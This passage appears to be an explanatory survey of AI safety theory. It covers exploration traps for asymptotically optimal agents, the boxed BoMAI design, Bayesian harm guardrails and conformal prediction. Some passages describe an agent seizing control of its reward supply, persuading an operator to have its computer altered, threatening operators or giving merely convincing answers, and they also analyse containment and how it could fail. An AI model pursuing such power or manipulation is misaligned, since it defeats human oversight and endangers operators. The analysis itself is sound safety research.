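Sublinear regret is a stronger requirement here, because it compares the agent with what was possible at the start. It is too strong for general environments, because worst-case regret grows linearly when the agent can be caught in a trap, as Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) point out in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. They get sublinear regret only by assuming recoverability, which means that an agent can follow even the worst policy for a while, switch to the best one and still recover most of the value.

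Low regret doesn't imply strong asymptotic optimality. Dann and colleagues' algorithm that mistreats patients less and less often has sublinear regret, but its optimality gap does not converge to zero.

### The theorem

Asymptotic optimality does not require an agent to avoid traps. Leike and colleagues warn that it even forces the agent to explore them all, in case they contain "hidden treasure". Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove this formally in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

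An event $E$ is "accessible infinitely often" if some recognisable situation keeps recurring forever and a fixed plan, carried out for $k$ steps from that situation, brings $E$ about with probability at least ε. The plan and the test for the situation must both be computable. The theorem applies to an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, provided the true environment offers no way to earn near-maximal rewards forever. With probability 1, either $E$ happens or $E$ stops being accessible.

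If $E$ is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to be destroyed. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They argue that an agent acting in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself, much as a psychiatric hospital takes away even a patient's pens. They don't define destruction, because the theorem holds for any event, including the agent killing somebody.

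### Why the agent has to try everything

Suppose the robot takes a short cut 20 times and then never again, although it passes the entrance every day. In their proof, Cohen and colleagues imagine a second warehouse that is identical to the real one until the robot's 21st trip through the short cut. From that trip on, the robot receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step, whatever it does.

The robot never makes the 21st trip, so it sees the same things and behaves the same way in both warehouses. In the imagined warehouse, the best policy at the entrance has value 1. If the robot earns 0.5 per step, it falls short by 0.5 every time it passes the entrance, forever, so it is not strongly asymptotically optimal there.

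But if the real warehouse is computable, so is the imagined one, since a program can simulate the real one, count the trips and then change the rewards. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must therefore be asymptotically optimal in the imagined warehouse, however unlikely that warehouse is. So the robot can't have stopped after 20 trips, and the same argument rules out stopping after any other number.

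Cohen and colleagues call the result the Try Everything Lemma. If a recognisable situation recurs infinitely often, the agent carries out every computable plan from that situation infinitely often. They extend the argument to plans of several steps by induction. The agent has to take the first step infinitely often, so it is infinitely often one step away from completing a two-step plan. An imagined environment that rewards the second step then forces the agent to take that step as well, and the same reasoning applies to each further step.

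The rest is short. If each separate try brings about $E$ with probability at least ε, the chance that $E$ hasn't happened after $n$ tries is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With ε = 0.01, the robot's chance of survival is at most 37% after 100 tries, 0.7% after 500 and 0.004% after 1,000. The number of tries has no limit, so the chance of surviving them all is zero.

### The weak version

For weakly optimal agents, Cohen and colleagues state a similar theorem in which the dangerous situation has to recur "regularly", meaning in a positive share of all steps. A situation that occurs every thousandth step meets this condition, but one that occurs only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on does not, because its share of steps tends to zero.

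The proof of this version seems to have a gap when the danger is more than one step away. It shows that the agent can't *regularly* be one step from completing a plan and not take that step. It then concludes that this happens only finitely often, which doesn't follow.

The theorem for weakly optimal agents is secure only when a single action from the recurring situation can bring about the harm. Suppose a robot earns 0.9 per step in the main hall, and the danger is at the loading dock, one step away. Walking there earns nothing. If each step's reward counts half as much as the one before, then even a dangerous action that paid the maximum forever would give a weighted average reward of only 0.5 from the hall, compared with 0.9 for staying. The robot can visit the dock more and more rarely, turn back every time without taking the dangerous action, and still be weakly optimal. A strongly optimal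 agent can't decline that action at the dock infinitely often, however rare its visits are, so the strong version of the theorem doesn't have this problem.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

Asymptotically optimal agents fall into traps mainly because they must be optimal in *every* computable environment, and within that class no amount of experience can rule out a reward on the next try. Cohen and colleagues defend this requirement by arguing that the real world is not a small system whose full state the agent can observe, and that an advanced agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance.

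An agent can explore less if its designer knows more about the environment. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, describe an agent that eventually acts optimally at every step in any finite class of deterministic environments. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least one candidate environment, so an agent that acts on the most favourable remaining candidate can be wrong only a limited number of times. It may still have to take risks, but it doesn't have to repeat them forever. If five tries are enough and each carries a 1% risk of destruction, the agent survives with about 95% probability. The guarantee doesn't apply if the true environment is outside the class.

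Another option is to assume there are no traps. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a milder condition, that every state is "escapable", meaning the agent can leave it and get back to the states that the best policy keeps visiting. Trying everything then takes time but does no permanent damage. The condition doesn't hold for a robot that can be destroyed.

The assumption about near-maximal rewards, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven", is fairly weak because it allows the agent to receive the maximum reward infinitely often. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9 (each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before), an agent that receives rewards of 1 and 0 on alternate steps never has a value above 0.53. The assumption fails if the operators decide to give the agent almost the maximum reward forever and the agent can recognise this. The agent could then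 safely stop exploring, but it would no longer improve.

The theorem also assumes that the danger stays accessible, at a risk that doesn't shrink towards zero. Suppose the risk is 1/4 on the first try, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on. The chance of surviving every try is then one half. By the theorem's definition, destruction has become inaccessible for this agent, even though it keeps taking the risk and has lost no abilities.

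"Incapacitated" is therefore sometimes the wrong word. If a warehouse owner puts a locked gate across the lift shaft, the robot can no longer fall down it but can still do its job. Cohen and colleagues concede that the word doesn't suit a chess-playing program that cannot destroy itself. So the theorem allows a good outcome as well as two bad ones, but something other than the agent's caution must produce the good one.

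### When does the destruction happen?

The theorem is a long-run result that gives no time bound, because it doesn't specify how fast $n$ goes to infinity. An eventual guarantee of safety has the same weakness.

In Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal agent, for example, the chance of starting a burst of random exploration at step $n$ is $1/n$. The expected number of bursts is about 14 in the first million steps and reaches 500 only after around $10^{217}$ steps. Even if every burst carried a 1% risk of destruction, a robot on this schedule would have about an 87% chance of surviving its first million steps.

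But the schedule is also certain to start a burst at step one. The theorem is compatible with a robot that outlasts its warehouse and with one that is destroyed on its first trip. Which is more likely depends on how the particular agent explores.

### The agents that the theorem covers

Cohen and colleagues apply their result to three Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to possible environments, and updates it after each observation to get the posterior.

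**Thompson sampling** draws one environment at random from the posterior, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap to the best policy tends to zero, at an unknown rate. They also prove that the agent isn't strongly optimal. In their counterexample, it infinitely often makes a two-step detour that loses reward, to check whether a better option has opened up. Cohen and colleagues list Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but Leike and colleagues' 2016 paper leaves that question open, so this agent's place on the list is less certain than the others'.

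**BayesExp** is weakly asymptotically optimal. It explores whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. When it explores, it follows the policy it expects to change its beliefs the most.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) shows that Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, is strongly optimal if it doesn't become more and more far-sighted with time. This settled an open question. Lattimore and Hutter had proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, because such a policy would have to stop exploring, and the environment could then change without the agent noticing. Inq gets around this by exploring at random. An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ explores less and less often but never stops.

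Inq considers "expeditions" of every length $m$. At each step, its probability of following a given expedition is proportional to the expected information gain, up to a cap of $1/(m^2(m+1))$. The cap is 1/2 for one-step expeditions and 1/12 for each two-step expedition. Inq decides at every step whether to continue, so long expeditions are rare. Its prior contains finite uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information, and its probability of exploring tends to zero.

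The argument from the imagined warehouse may also apply to newer agents. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) presents AIQI, which learns the value of actions directly instead of modelling the environment, and proves that AIQI's shortfall eventually stays within a fixed margin. The argument applies to such an agent if the guarantee also holds in the imagined warehouse and the best attainable value in the real one stays below the maximum by more than the margin.

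Cohen and colleagues also tested approximate versions of their three agents in a simulated grid of 10 by 10 cells. Some cells gave a reward of 1 three times out of four, but the nearest was at least five moves from the start. Each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever, so an agent that steps onto five new cells at random has about a one-in-three chance of avoiding every trap. The agents' priors gave traps the same weight as empty cells, but all three still explored until they fell into one. Over 20 simulations, they did worse than an agent that left exploration to a mentor. This is one small and unusually dangerous environment, but the agents fell into traps within the length of an experiment.

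### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments. It has no separate rule for exploration, so it explores only when it expects to gain by it. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version that has two actions. Action 0 always pays 0.5. Action 1 pays nothing before some unknown step $i$ and pays 1 from then on, or else it never pays at all. The prior gives "never" a probability of 1/2 and each start time $i$ a probability of

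$$\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)},$$

which is 1/4 for $i = 0$. The discount factor is 0.9.

If the agent never explores, its value is 0.5. If it tries action 1 once, at step 0, there is a 1/4 chance that it earns 1 forever. Otherwise it loses one step's reward and goes back to action 0, for a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The total is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875,$$

so exploring is worthwhile.

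Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every start time up to 100, and the probability of "never" rises to 102/103. The value of trying again later is then at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455,$$

which is less than 0.5, so the agent never explores again. The same calculation shows that a failure at step 9 is already enough to stop it. With a discount factor of 0.99 the agent cares more about the distant future, and the calculation rules out further exploration only after a failure at step 99 or later.

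### What does giving up asymptotic optimality cost?

If action 1 starts giving reward at step 500, the agent that stopped at step 100 gets half the reward it could, forever. By its own estimate, the chance that it is making this mistake is 1/103, or about 1%. Cohen and colleagues recall that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous every day, but he never tested it, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to.

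The loss can be larger where there is always something better to find. *Exploration Unbound* (2024) gives an example with infinitely many actions and unlimited rewards in which an agent that stops exploring is never optimal. It also shows that an agent that always explores is never optimal either, because it never uses what it has found.

Giving up asymptotic optimality is a smaller loss for real software than it sounds. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic program can be even weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, because an environment can run a copy of the program, predict its next action and reward only the other actions.

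Giving up asymptotic optimality doesn't make an agent safe. Suppose that in the example above, trying action 1 gives a reward of 1 forever with probability 55% and destroys the agent with probability 45%. Trying it has a value of 0.55, which is more than 0.5, so a Bayes-optimal agent takes the risk at the first opportunity. How careful the agent is depends on its prior. Leike and colleagues note that a sufficiently bad prior can also lock the agent into almost any poor policy, as long as that policy yields some reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes added exploration, such as Thompson sampling, as a remedy for AIXI's failure to converge, but this remedy brings back the exploration that the theorem is about.

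In a comment on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a forum post about the paper, computer scientist Wei Dai asked why its conclusion was that artificial agents need "parenting" and not just that they should be Bayes-optimal. The reply was that the two are compatible, because parenting in its simplest form would help a Bayes-optimal agent. The post recommends that agents leave exploration to a person or another trusted party.

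## What do proposals for safe advanced AI prove about the period before convergence?

Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI) is a theoretical agent that leaves exploration to a person. It aims only to do at least as well as that person, so it doesn't have to try everything. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed it to address a different danger, which is that a very capable agent could collect the most reward by seizing control of whatever supplies the reward and keeping people from taking it back. They call an agent "unambitious" if it has no incentive to gain such power, and they prove that BoMAI probably becomes unambitious in the long run.

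### The sealed room

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and gives a reward between 0 and 1. Episodes have a limited length, and BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode only. If the operator presses the button to leave, the agent gets zero reward for all the remaining steps, and the door opens only after that. An extended version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), also gives a design for the room, which is a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums in between and a Faraday cage to block radio signals.

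BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, after the operator has left. By then the episode's rewards are final, so gaining power outside can't increase the reward the agent is trying to maximise.

In some episodes a second person, the mentor, chooses all the actions. BoMAI hands over an episode with probability $\min(1, \eta \cdot IG)$, where $IG$ is the information it expects to gain from watching the mentor and η is a constant. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, to within any margin, and that the exploration probability tends to zero. The expected sum of the *squares* of the exploration probabilities is at most

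$$\frac{\eta \times \text{entropy of the prior}}{w(\text{true environment}) \times w(\text{true mentor policy})},$$

where $w$ is the prior probability. The entropy measures how uncertain the agent is at the start. With η = 1, an entropy of 100 and prior probabilities of one in a million each, the expected number of episodes with an exploration probability of 10% or more is at most $10^{16}$. The bound is finite, but it depends on the unknown environment.

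### A prior that penalises memory

The argument about the sealed room describes the agent's real situation, but the agent acts on a learned model of that situation. At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the world-model with the highest posterior probability and uses it to plan. Everything the agent has seen may fit both a model in which the reward is the number the operator typed and a model in which the reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding. The two models make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. Under the second model, though, the agent could gain by persuading the operator to start something outside the room that later changes the stored number.

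Cohen and colleagues deal with this through the prior. Each world-model is a program that can use unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ cells during an episode. Its prior probability is proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where the penalty parameter β lies between 0 and 1. A model that needs ten more cells than another starts out about a thousand times less probable if β is 0.5, and $10^{20}$ times less probable if β is 0.01.

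Nothing outside affects the room while the door is shut, so the true model can wait until the episode ends to compute what happened outside. A model in which the agent's actions change the current rewards through the outside world has to track that world during the episode, which should take extra memory cells. Cohen and colleagues call a model "benign" if its rewards correspond to some real quantity that an episode's actions can't influence through the outside world. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one.

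The 2021 version offers some evidence for the assumption. For each of ten simulated control tasks, Cohen and colleagues looked up the smallest neural network among the above-median entries on a public leaderboard. Tasks with more state variables generally had wider networks, from 8 units for a pendulum with 3 variables to 1,600 for a walking robot with 24. But an easier walking task, also with 24 variables, needed only 400. They call this evidence preliminary, and it falls far short of establishing the assumption, which covers *every* accurate model that isn't benign and would be false if even one of them were compact.

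### The Eventual Benignity theorem

Write $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ for the most probable world-model at the start of episode $i$. Under the memory assumption, and if the prior gives the true environment and the mentor's policy some positive probability, then

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\bigl(\exists\, i_0 \;\; \forall\, i > i_0:\; \hat\nu^{(i)} \text{ is benign}\bigr) = 1.$$

For any failure probability δ, a harsh enough penalty makes it at least 1 − δ likely that BoMAI plans with a benign model in every episode after some episode $i_0$. For any fixed β, the theorem leaves some chance that no such episode exists. Like a finite-sample guarantee, it has a failure probability, but it doesn't bound $i_0$, which can differ from run to run.

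In the proof, the most probable model eventually predicts the consequences of BoMAI's own behaviour almost perfectly. If β is small, it also eventually stops using more memory than the true model, with high probability. By assumption, a model that was accurate but not benign would have to use more memory than the true one, so from then on it can't be the most probable.

For 99% confidence, the proof requires β to be small enough that the prior probability of the true model is more than 100 times the total for all models that use more memory. If the true model's program has a one-in-a-million share of the prior over programs, before the memory penalty, β must be below about one in a hundred million. The designer doesn't know that share, and it would be far smaller for a program that simulates the real world.

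An agent with a benign model may still be dishonest. Cohen and colleagues note that BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, but these need to be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference. They consider this tolerable because people can discover a bad answer, learn from it and try again. They take threats against the operator more seriously, but point out that the operator could defeat most of them by going home and doing nothing.

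### Before the starting episode

Before episode $i_0$, BoMAI may be planning with a model that isn't benign. For example, it might give the operator a plausible reason to have a technician alter the computer the next day. The theorem doesn't limit the number of such episodes or the harm each one does. If one of these plans worked, the guarantee might never take effect, because the proof assumes that nobody tampers with the computer.

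The mentor gives some protection at the start, when there is a lot to learn and a large η means the mentor leads nearly every episode. But this protection can end too soon. If two models make the same predictions about what happens when the mentor is in charge, watching the mentor gives no information about which is right. BoMAI could therefore stop handing episodes to the mentor while the model it rates most probable is still dangerous, and the model's error would be discovered only when BoMAI acted on it.

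In the conclusion of the 2021 version, Cohen and colleagues write that they "can only offer informal claims" about this period. One claim is that a high probability of eventual unambitiousness doesn't come about by accident, which suggests that everything pushes the agent towards unambitiousness throughout its lifetime. But the warehouse robot that gives up the short cut after its first collision also follows a rule that consistently pushes it towards safety, and the rule doesn't prevent that collision.

 

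Their other, more substantial claim is that BoMAI should quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, since mentors can demonstrate this as often as they like. It should take much longer to learn enough to make elaborate plans in the outside world, because it never observes that world directly. If it learns in that order, it is harmless at first because it doesn't know enough to make such plans, and later because it knows they earn no reward.

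The order is plausible but unproven, and an operator who types in large amounts of research data could speed up the dangerous half. The demonstrations also don't seem to settle the problem of the stored reward, because the agent would see its reward stop when the door opens even if the reward were whatever number the memory ends up holding. Cohen and colleagues call their argument "hand-waving", and add that no other algorithm for general intelligence had a proof of even eventual unambitiousness.

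### Cosmic rays and certainty

An eventual guarantee may be the best that anyone can hope for. One argument for this considers an agent that correctly infers from evidence what people value. Such an agent can arrive at almost any set of values, depending on what it observes, so some finite sequence of observations would convince it that everybody would be better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in computer memory, and there is a tiny but positive probability that the flips produce this sequence, so even a flawless design isn't safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. Long-run safety still seems achievable, because the share of corrupted bits settles to a low average that a competent learner could allow for.

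This argument rules out a failure probability of exactly zero, but not a very small one. Suppose that misleading the agent takes 1,000 particular bit flips within the same hour, each with an independent probability of $10^{-10}$. The probability that all of them happen in a given hour is $10^{-10000}$. Over $10^{20}$ hours, far longer than the age of the universe, it is at most $10^{-9980}$, which is negligible for a guarantee with a δ of one in a million.

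Over an infinite lifetime, the argument either rules out eventual safety as well or leaves room for a small lifetime risk. If the same 1,000 flips were enough to mislead the agent in every hour forever, and the hours were independent, the agent would be misled infinitely often with probability 1, so eventual safety would fail. Eventual safety is possible only if the agent becomes harder to mislead as its evidence accumulates, and then the lifetime risk can be small too. For example, if the risk is one in ten billion in the first hour and halves every hour, the total over all time is at most two in ten billion.

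Cosmic rays are therefore a poor reason to settle for a guarantee that holds only eventually. A better reason is that nobody knows how to bound how long learning takes in very general environments. Such bounds exist for narrower classes of environment. Delegative reinforcement learning, which lets the agent pass a decision to an advisor, has one even in environments with traps.

### Safety and usefulness in the same limit

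An agent can also become safe by becoming useless. If it needs so much computation or data to be safe that everyone switches to a less safe system, its behaviour in the limit is a poor guide to what happens in practice. An analysis of safety in a limit should therefore also cover competitiveness in that limit.

BoMAI passes part of this test, because for any fixed β its performance theorem also holds as the number of episodes grows. But the safety theorem needs a small β, which slows learning. Lowering β to make the eventual guarantee more certain can therefore delay the time when it applies. For example, when β is one in a hundred million, a model needs about 27 more bits of evidence for each extra memory cell. If the true model needs a million cells, and a cruder model needs almost none but predicts worse by one bit per episode, the true model takes about 27 million episodes to overtake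 the cruder one, compared with one million if β were 0.5.

The true model would also have to simulate the entire world, which no computer can do. One defence is that BoMAI would start with rough models that take little compute, and that these might already be good enough to outperform people. But the proof doesn't cover these models, so if the defence is right, BoMAI would be competitive during a period for which it has no safety theorem.

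### The most cautious plausible theory

A different approach is to act on uncertainty without waiting for it to disappear. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail, a program that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks it if the probability of harm may be above a threshold $C$. The guardrail uses many theories of how the world works, one of which is true, though nobody knows which one. Each theory has a posterior probability and predicts how likely the action is to cause harm.

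The paper compares the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right. A majority vote fails if the right member is in the minority. Following the most alarmed member is always safe, but then a single far-fetched theory can block everything. As a compromise, the paper proposes following the most cautious theory that is still plausible, and gives two ways of choosing it.

The simpler guarantee assumes independent observations drawn from the same distribution. For each action, the guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. With probability 1, there is a time $N$ after which this theory's estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm, but the guarantee doesn't cover the period before $N$.

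Before $N$, the estimate can be too low. Suppose theory A has a posterior probability of 90% and predicts a 1% risk, while theory B has a posterior probability of 10% and predicts a 5% risk. The guardrail multiplies each theory's probability by its predicted risk and uses the prediction of the theory with the larger product. The products are 0.009 for A and 0.005 for B, so it estimates 1%. If B is true, the real risk is five times higher. Once the evidence has raised B's probability to 90%, the products are 0.001 for A and 0.045 for B, so the guardrail correctly estimates 5%.

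How long an agent takes to distinguish the true theory from a rival depends on how similar their predictions are. Suppose the true theory gives an event a probability of 50% and a rival gives it 40%. Starting from equal odds, the agent needs about 340 observations on average to reach odds of a thousand to one in favor of the true theory. If the rival gives the event a probability of 49%, the agent needs about 35,000.

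Independence is also unrealistic for a learning agent, whose own actions affect what it sees next. Without it, the posterior probability of the true theory may never approach 1. For this case, Bengio and colleagues aim only to keep the true theory among those the guardrail considers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior probability. This is an instance of Ville's inequality, which they explain with a share price. If a price never rises on average, the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. The inverse of the true theory's posterior probability behaves like such a price.

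The guardrail therefore ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. Call the resulting list $I_t^\alpha$, and let $\tau^*$ be the true theory, with prior probability $P(\tau^*)$. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then

$$P\Bigl(\forall\, t, x:\;\; \text{risk}(x \mid \tau^*) \le \max_{\tau \in I_t^\alpha} \text{risk}(x \mid \tau)\Bigr) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

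where $x$ is any action in its context. The truth keeps a posterior probability above α, and the combined probability of any group of theories is at most 1, so the truth always stays on the list. This is an anytime guarantee, valid from the first step.

If the true theory has a prior probability of 1% and δ is 5%, α has to be below 0.0005. If the leading theory has a probability of 10%, the list could then contain up to about 4,600 theories, and the guardrail blocks an action if even one of them puts the risk above $C$. While there is little evidence, almost every theory is plausible and the guardrail may block almost everything. The agent still has a burn-in period, but it spends that period failing to act instead of causing harm. The period could last forever if the blocked actions are the only ones that would provide the missing evidence. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among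 their open problems and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

The designer must also choose α without knowing the true theory's prior probability. If the designer overestimates it, the guardrail may drop the true theory more often than δ allows. The guarantee doesn't apply if the true theory isn't among the theories considered.

Keeping a list also helps with a problem like the one with BoMAI's stored reward. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the system *records* harm. As long as the recording works, the evidence can't distinguish them, so their relative probabilities don't change from the prior. BoMAI needs its prior to favour the right model, whereas the guardrail can keep both theories on its list, if α is small enough, and use the higher of their risk estimates. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory,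 the guardrail can block even the first attempt.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on an agent in a simulated bandit problem, where it repeatedly chooses among ten actions. The agent can see ten features of each action, each either 0 or 1, but not which features count towards the reward. An action's average reward is the number of counted features that equal 1, and the actual reward varies around this average with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a certain threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the average reward one would expect from the best action, so the actions the agent prefers are often the most dangerous.

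The agent starts by treating the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible hidden lists as equally probable. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail blocks all ten actions. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail. For comparison, they included one guardrail that averages the risk over all theories and one that is given the true theory.

With α close to 0, the guardrail for dependent data blocked almost everything, so there were few deaths and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and deaths were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, sometimes the reverse. The guardrail for independent data was also very cautious, although its assumptions were false in this experiment. So the experiment doesn't show that the cautious rule achieves a better balance than averaging.

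Even the cheating guardrail had a high death rate at a threshold of $C = 0.1$, because it can allow 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk of death, and an agent that takes all 25 dies 93% of the time.

For this problem, the theorem guarantees that the estimate is high enough with probability at least $1 - 1024\alpha$. This bound is 95% for α = 0.00005 and 49% for α = 0.0005, and it gives no guarantee for α above about 0.001. In the simulations with large α, the estimates were high enough much more often than the bound requires, but this was because of the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk.

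### A bound for every training step

These guardrails need exact posterior probabilities, which are infeasible to compute for realistic problems. In the 2026 Scientist AI proposal, a neural network called the Predictor learns to approximate them instead. Unlike in BoMAI, convergence here means that the Predictor gets closer to the posterior for a fixed dataset as computation increases.

At the end of perfect training, the Predictor *is* the posterior. Bengio and colleagues argue that using it behind a guardrail is then safe, provided that the guardrail is adequate when it has the exact posterior to work with. Real training stops earlier, and on the way it might produce a dangerous Predictor. Unlike the limit result in the appendix, Theorem 5.26 covers every training step $t$:

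$$P(\text{the Predictor at step } t \text{ is dangerous}) \le C_{bad} \times R_{shell}.$$

A Predictor is "dangerous" if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. If that amount is 0.1 and the harm would otherwise have a 1% probability, a Predictor is dangerous when using it raises the probability above about 1.1%.

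Bengio and colleagues define the other two terms by sorting all possible Predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. $R_{shell}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. $C_{bad}$ is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous share within a band. If at most one in a billion Predictors in each band is dangerous before training, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million at any step.

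The proof is short. Within each band, the share of dangerous Predictors is at most $C_{bad} \times R_{shell}$ by definition, so the average over all bands is too. The result depends almost entirely on Requirement 5.23, the extra assumption that one finite $C_{bad}$ holds for every band and every step. Even a finite $C_{bad}$ can be too large for the bound to be useful. In the example above, a $C_{bad}$ of ten billion would give a bound of 10, which is uninformative because a probability never exceeds 1.

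Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both numbers to be small. They consider only harms that take many coordinated errors, such as a long series of false "safe" verdicts that all serve the same plan. If a plan needs 100 such errors and a random Predictor makes each with an independent probability of 10%, the chance that it makes them all is one in $10^{100}$. Training also never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world, so it does not directly favor dangerous answers.

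The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the errors are independent. If one misunderstanding produces all 100 errors, they may occur together with a probability of 10%. Training might also favour such a misunderstanding for reasons unrelated to harm, which would make $C_{bad}$ large. Measuring $C_{bad}$ directly looks difficult, because it would mean comparing trained networks with random ones that have the same low loss, and a random network almost never has a low loss. The paper therefore relies on argument, not measurement, to support small values of $C_{bad}$.

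The bound applies to each step separately, not to a whole run. This matters less than it would for the warehouse robot, because a Predictor that nobody uses does no harm. But if a company deployed 1,000 successive versions, each with a one-in-a-million risk of being dangerous, the risk that at least one was dangerous could be as high as one in a thousand.

The paper's theorem doesn't cover people who misuse an honest Predictor, hostile queries, agents that others build on top of the Predictor, or several Predictors that interact. The paper also measures danger by the posterior, so a hazard with no evidence in the dataset doesn't count. And it leaves out harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation, such as when a robot hits someone because it hasn't yet learned that the short cut is dangerous.

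## Does a correct long-run error rate protect any single decision?

A robot with too little data can still act cautiously if it can estimate how uncertain its predictions are. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that expresses this uncertainty as a set of possible outcomes. A prediction is a miss if the true outcome lies outside the set, and the designer chooses the target miss rate, α. Suppose the warehouse robot predicts where a worker will be when the robot reaches a crossing. It outputs a stretch of the aisle instead of a single point, and stops if its path runs through that stretch.

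### The guarantee for exchangeable data

In the simplest version, the robot has a fixed model and a record of its errors on 99 past crossings that it didn't use to fit the model. For α = 0.1, it sorts these errors and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.8 metres. Its next prediction set contains every position within 0.8 metres of the predicted one.

The guarantee requires the 99 past cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so with probability 90% it is among the 90 smallest and the set contains the worker. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (Principato and Stoltz, 2026) explains that for $n$ past cases without ties, the set contains the worker with probability between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n+1). These bounds hold for any model,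 though a bad model gives wide sets. A small α requires a lot of data. With a miss rate of one in a million, the robot needs 999,999 past cases before it can rule out any position.

The 90% is an average over situations. If the robot spends 80% of its trips in quiet aisles, where it never misses, and 20% in busy ones, where it misses half the time, its overall miss rate is 10%. The 90% is also an average over the records the robot might have collected. For independent data, *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) cites a bound on the expected gap between the hit probability given the actual record and its target. With 99 past cases, this gap is at most about 0.06.

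Exchangeability fails if the warehouse changes its shifts, or if workers learn to keep away from the robot. In the second case the robot's own behaviour changes the data.

### Steering the miss rate

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumption. Their method builds each set with a working level $\alpha_t$ in place of α, and adjusts the level after every outcome:

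$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and γ is the step size, set to 0.005 in their experiments. With α = 0.1, a miss then lowers the level by 0.0045, which widens the next set, and a hit raises it by 0.0005, which narrows the next set. Nine hits cancel one miss, so if the level stays within a fixed range, about a tenth of the predictions must be misses in the long run.

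The level does stay within a fixed range. If it falls below 0, the method outputs the full set of all outcomes, which can't miss, so the level rises again. If it goes above 1, the method outputs the empty set, which always misses, so the level falls. Each step is smaller than γ, so the level never leaves the range from −γ to 1 + γ. Adding up $T$ updates gives

$$\alpha_{T+1} - \alpha_1 = \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

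and dividing by $T\gamma$ gives the guarantee:

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\} + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

If the level starts at 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T.

| Predictions | Permitted deviation from 0.1 | Permitted miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.81 | Anything |
| 1,000 | 0.181 | 0 to 28.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.0181 | 8.2% to 11.8% |

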